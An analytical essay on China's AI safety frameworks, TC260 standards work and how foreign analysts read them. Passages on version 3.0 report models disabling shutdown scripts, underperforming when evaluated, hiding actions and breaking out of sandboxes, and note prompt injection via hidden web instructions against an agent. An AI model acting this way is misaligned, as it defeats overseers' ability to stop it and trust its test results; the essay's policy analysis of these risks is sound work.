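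The guide is for companies that provide generative AI services. Before an incident, they should set up response teams, hold drills and monitor their models' inputs and outputs. During one, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and must report significant cases to regulators. Afterwards, they should review what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories of incident, taken from an existing cybersecurity standard. *AI Safety in China* #23, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, groups them into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. Companies judge an incident's severity by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The most severe of the four levels includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

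Concordia AI found that the emergency guide refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and doesn't mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse. The omission is striking because the guide came out a week after the framework, which includes "circuit breakers". Concordia AI points out that the guide's reporting channels and response teams could still be useful in a larger emergency.

TC260 took up the idea of emergency controls four months later, in the draft guide on the safe use of AI. The guide asks organisations to plan for one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown, and says that machines that work near people must have a manual switch. The ethics guidelines of May 2026 are more general. SESEC (2026) lists nine principles, including that control remains with humans, and China Daily quotes a request to keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention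 and correction" at key stages. TC260 repeated the central idea of the trustworthy AI appendix in both documents, but only the draft guide says much about how to carry it out.

#### WG9 and the priorities of April 2026

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group on AI safety. A group on emerging technologies, which also covered subjects such as quantum computing, had previously handled most of this work. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9, and the vice-chairs come from CNCERT/CC, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for testing information security. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports 89 members, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

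At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published on 4 April are more ordinary. *AI Safety in China* #26 lists six: the grading of applications, the assessment of companies' safety capabilities, human-like AI services, AI agents, safety guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. None is specifically about weapons misuse or loss of control, though guardrails and agents come closest. The inclusion of guardrails is a small sign of progress, since a guide to them was only a proposal in early 2025. The standards for grading and safety capabilities had advanced furthest by the spring, and SESEC's agenda for the meetings (2026) already lists both as drafts for comment.

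The work on agents goes further than the rest. The CAC proposed a mandatory standard, with the telecoms company China Mobile leading the drafting. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, limits on the tools an agent may use, blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. If these requirements remain in the final standard, something like the "one-click control" of version 2.0 would become mandatory. Some participants objected that the technology is immature, that nobody has clearly defined an agent, and that binding rules could hold back innovation.

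The hurry over standards on agents probably had more to do with OpenClaw, an agent that spread quickly in China early in 2026, than with version 2.0. CNCERT/CC and other agencies warned that attackers could use hidden instructions on web pages to make OpenClaw leak data. TC260 drafted a separate guide to installing and running it, and Concordia AI expects the episode to speed up the standards on agents considerably. The mandatory standard on human-like services deals with emotional dependence, a risk described in version 2.0, but TC260 is writing it to support a CAC regulation that became final in April 2026.

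TC260 had still not revised its January 2025 standards plan by then, and Concordia AI thought that updating it to reflect version 2.0 might be among WG9's first tasks. Version 3.0 came out five months later, so any new plan would have to be based on that version instead.

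## How foreign analysts read the frontier risks, up to version 3.0 in September 2026

Analysts disagree about how much version 1.0 dealt with frontier risks, the possible large-scale harms from the most capable AI. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing but writes in English for readers abroad, credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in *AI Safety in China* #17. In a May 2026 podcast conversation, published as ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the same document "super high level" and "very light" on AI safety.

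The two judgements conflict less than they seem to. Version 1.0 covered both weapons misuse and loss of control, which is a lot for a first official list of risks. But it gave little indication of what anyone would do about loss of control, and on that point Sheehan's description is the better one.

### Carnegie's reading of version 2.0

Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 is mainly for a domestic audience. They argue that a text for Chinese officials and developers is much more likely to reflect their thinking and preview later rules than one for foreigners, which would be part of China's AI diplomacy. Version 2.0 includes a few calls for international cooperation, such as sharing information on new AI threats, but Sheehan and Singer think China hopes to lead by example abroad and isn't preparing any specific international agreement.

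A domestic audience is good evidence that standards will follow but weaker evidence of sincerity, because officials can also write things for each other that they don't intend to act on. Sheehan's later account of talking to people involved is more informative. When asked about the safety passages in September 2025, they said, in his paraphrase, that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. That answer is hard to reconcile with either a purely diplomatic exercise or a settled policy.

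Sheehan and Singer also see no sign that the party treats the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 equally. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns, and they expect this to continue. In the podcast, Sheehan described the pattern as part of a sequence, "control, harness, govern", that China had already followed with the internet. From 2021 to 2023, regulators dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI because of their effects on public information. The government then turned to spreading AI through the economy under its "AI+" plan, and is only now starting to address the wider social effects. On this account, the guidance covers frontier risks well before binding law would.

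Sheehan and Singer also find that China still gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in practice as well as in rhetoric. They think its AI policy community hopes to avoid choosing between development and safety by relying on technical standards and model evaluations, which experts can revise quickly and which burden companies less than new regulations would. But by May 2026, Sheehan still considered Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks "nowhere near the level" of American laboratories' testing. Sheehan thinks this is because Chinese developers already have so many legal obligations that they add little voluntary testing, while American developers have historically had few obligations and put more effort into tests of their own.

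This difference complicates Sheehan and Singer's comparison with the NIST framework, in which they expected China to make its guidance binding much faster. SESEC similarly predicted that the grading scheme in version 2.0 would lead to many national and sector standards. A year later, China had moved fast on labelling, where the CAC already had rules to enforce, but the grading standard was still a draft when version 3.0 came out. The prediction has held best where regulators wanted binding rules anyway. The proposed mandatory standard on AI agents will be its first proper test for frontier risks.

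Despite these reservations, Sheehan and Singer end by suggesting that the growing technical detail may mean Beijing is "giving real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic.

Geopolitechs also presents version 2.0 as more serious than its predecessor. The newsletter calls version 1.0 a "declaration" of why and in which directions China should govern AI, and version 2.0 an "operational manual" for how to do it, at which stages, and how to respond when something goes wrong. Its evidence includes the kill switches, the shared risk databases and the guidelines for each stage of the life cycle. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the same article calls version 1.0 a governance "toolbox", and that version already had a table of countermeasures and separate guidelines for developers and users. Version 2.0 also gives little practical guidance for the most extreme cases. It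 mentions "one-click control" but doesn't explain how to build it.

Geopolitechs' coverage gives evidence for both a domestic and an international audience. It describes a shift "from a domestic focus to an international presence", and the title of its first article on version 1.0 presented the framework as a bid to lead global standards. Yet it expects the CAC to concentrate on domestic regulation and leave diplomacy to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China is founding. If that division of labour holds, it supports Carnegie's reading.

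### The think tank that ranked loss of control lower

CAICT, the state research institute for communications technology, published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, two months after version 2.0 came out. In the report, CAICT put loss of control well down its list. The institute comes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, not the CAC, and plays a central part in China's standards and safety evaluations. Concordia AI summarised the report in *AI Safety in China* #24.

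CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the technology's maturity. Severe risks that occur in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are common but do less damage. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) gets "medium-low priority". CAICT considers the potential harm very high, but the near-term likelihood and the technology's maturity low. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

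The ranking is evidence against any claim that the whole Chinese government had made loss of control a leading concern. It doesn't contradict version 2.0, because TC260 had listed the risk without ranking it against the others. CAICT's method is also designed to favour present dangers over future ones, so an institute that used it would raise the priority of loss of control as soon as the warning signs became common.

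CAICT gave far more attention to cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. CAICT did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because the institute's president had publicly stressed those risks. It also observed that foreign evaluations usually look for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. This agrees with Sheehan's account of what Chinese laboratories test.

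The same issue of the newsletter also contains contrary evidence. At the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, an expert committee proposed joint early warning and emergency procedures under the United Nations, including halting a model's deployment when a catastrophic risk appears. Concordia AI thought this could influence the CAC. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety, so Concordia AI concluded that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving the discussion.

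### Doubts about diplomacy

Some American specialists are much more sceptical of China's intentions, though they criticise its conduct in international talks rather than the framework. Hart told Axios, in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), that China had used earlier AI talks with the Biden administration mainly "to gather information about the United States". Beijing often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. Hart's proposed test for future talks is whether China's technical experts take part.

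Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations accepts that the United States and China will eventually have to cooperate on dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons. But he rates China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety as "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

These objections would be damaging if the framework were chiefly a diplomatic text. They matter less if Carnegie is right that its audience is domestic, because a government can refuse binding international commitments and still worry about its own power grid. The framework contains no international promises, so no one can cite it as proof that China would keep them.

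In the podcast, Sheehan raised a narrower doubt about weapons, calling it "half-baked". Sheehan suggested that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than the United States does, and so worries less about terrorists using AI to make weapons. The other speakers disagreed. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official who worked on China, replied that the Communist Party plans obsessively for worst cases, and that its lower concern more likely comes from assumptions about how much AI adds to existing dangers. Version 2.0's warning about terrorists lends some support to Gewirtz's view.

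By then both governments were also reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. Sheehan had heard conflicting accounts of the Chinese response. Some officials seemed to see the model as one more cyber problem, while others were "pretty shook".

### Frontier risks in version 3.0

Version 3.0 gives the best evidence so far on these disputes, because TC260 wrote it after a year in which several of the dangers had stopped being hypothetical. In the preface, the committee describes AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and says AI development is accelerating itself as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can predict and control.

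In version 1.0, TC260 discussed AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". The biggest change is that it now lists "deviation from expected behaviour" among the inherent risks of models, alongside invented facts and weak safeguards. To complete a task, a model may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass security measures, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

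A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models, when a user told them to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep running. Others noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models trying to improve their test scores also broke out of isolated environments into real systems. The last example fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although TC260 names no company. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control or interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

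This weakens the basis for CAICT's ranking. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, but TC260 now reports that early forms of it have happened. A disabled shutdown script is still far from an AI that permanently escapes human control, and TC260 seems to recognise this, since it keeps the extreme case under derivative risks, as something that may "even" happen.

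Version 3.0 has a separate group of risks for cyberattacks. The first is that attackers need less skill, because they can instruct an AI in ordinary language. The second is that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. TC260 adds that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of cyber capabilities, which probably refers to the lead of American models such as Mythos. The third is that an agent with a legitimate goal may break the rules, form its own intention to attack and carry the attack out. In severe cases, this could cause widespread incidents without warning.

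Other passages support the more sceptical parts of the Carnegie reading. The "primary task" in the statement of principles is still to promote AI innovation. TC260 says it matters that attackers can use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards because the model may then output illegal information, which in China includes political content. Export controls remain on the list of inherent risks.

In the same statement of principles, TC260 calls for active research into consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It also wants the World AI Cooperation Organization to have a full role in international governance. These lines are clearly meant for readers abroad, but most of the document consists of risks, measures and guidelines for people who build, run or supervise AI in China, so the domestic reading still fits better.

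### Countermeasures and the appendix on agents

TC260 devotes one chapter to technical countermeasures, in the same order as the risks, and another to governance. The governance chapter includes a section on a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out new technology under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. The sandbox is one of the more prominent safety measures, but it is also partly a measure to help development. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies presented it on state television as a way to give innovators room to experiment and make mistakes, according to 央广网.

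Testing is the countermeasure most relevant to models that deceive their evaluators. Li said that testers should change the content, scope and scenarios of their tests as the technology develops, and should combine periodic assessments with emergency tests. Changing scenarios makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for a particular test, but it would help less against a model that can tell whenever it is being tested, which is the problem TC260 describes. Companies are also supposed to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, and to be able to detect, locate and deal with faults.

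The second of three appendices is an "Agentic AI risk management framework". It runs to nine pages in the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on risk grading and two for the one on trustworthy AI. The agent risks described in the main text, which the framework has to manage, include stolen credentials, excessive permissions, misunderstood or hijacked goals, poisoned tools, and corrupted or stolen memories. Most are familiar security problems that become worse once software can act by itself. According to 华侨网, the law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that agents can now cause harm in the physical world as well as in virtual space, which he saw as the reason for giving agents and robots their own headings.

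Version 3.0 also partly answers Sheehan and Singer's complaint about open-source models. TC260 now says that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The television interviewer said that the new text sets red lines for downloading and using such models, with explicit prohibitions. The prohibitions go further than the assessments proposed in version 2.0, though criminals are unlikely to obey them. TC260 also criticizes closed models, whose rules it considers opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Chinese developers make similar points when they promote open models, so the comparison is not entirely impartial.

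### How analysts received version 3.0

On the day of the release, Reuters published an account of Chinese policy on loss of control, which The Straits Times carried as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It covers the first two versions and concludes that the authorities consider the danger "serious enough to plan for". Its strongest new evidence is President Xi's statement in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" and that authorities should watch AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, which are two of the framework's three categories. TC260 uses almost the same words about human control in the fifth principle of version 3.0. Chinese committees routinely echo their leaders, so the repetition reveals little about the drafters' own views, but it gives officials who care about the subject some political cover.

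Reuters also points to guidelines on agents that the CAC issued with other bodies in May. Under these guidelines, developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments.

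Concordia AI led its 23 September brief in *AI Safety in China* with version 3.0, under the title "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The title treats the framework as a clue to China's position in the talks. The framework could still be meant for a domestic audience, since negotiators can learn a lot from what the other side tells its own officials. A week later Concordia AI returned to open-weight models and asked whether it was safe for China to release its best ones. Its own monitoring suggests that loss of control is the risk that needs attention, since in May it had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

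The most developed sceptical reading is Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter article from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed while the Chinese debate control against speed, and that the party's immediate worry is that AI will weaken its command of information, data and social order. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six categories of AI risk in a September essay, starting with political security, which included fake videos of leaders that could set off unrest. Reuters, apparently writing about the same essay, highlighted Chen's warning that American models threaten China's critical infrastructure. Both concerns are real, but Lee fairly points out that Chen put political security first.

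Lee accepts that China has a community concerned with frontier risks, including Shanghai AI Laboratory. But Lee thinks this community has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, and that companies have more reason to fear violating content rules, which could end their business, than a distant catastrophe. Lee says the CAC's "latest governance framework" recognises loss of control and AI-related biological risks. But the news report Lee links to is dated 1 September, two weeks before version 3.0, so Lee may mean another CAC document. Concordia AI's brief of 10 September carries a headline about the regulator and the same two risks.

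Lee's account of who holds power is persuasive, but the framework doesn't fully fit it. Lee places the CAC among the institutions of control, and the CAC guided all three versions, so concern about frontier risks has spread beyond the weaker community, at least on paper. Lee also questions Xi's phrase "human control", asking "whose control?" Sheehan and Singer had suggested an answer a year earlier, writing that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's. A party preoccupied with control has its own reasons to fear such a system. That makes its interest in loss of control more believable, but doesn't make it the same as that of a safety researcher in California.

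In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) disagrees with Carnegie about the intended audience, calling version 3.0 "clearly aimed for Western audiences" because it also appeared in English. Sheehan and Singer had already judged that the English translations of earlier versions were not enough evidence for this view. Thorbecke is more convincing on the limits of what outsiders can see. The column cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West don't realise how far along Chinese work on self-improving AI is, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans, and said developers might have to speed up to "feel the risks" themselves.
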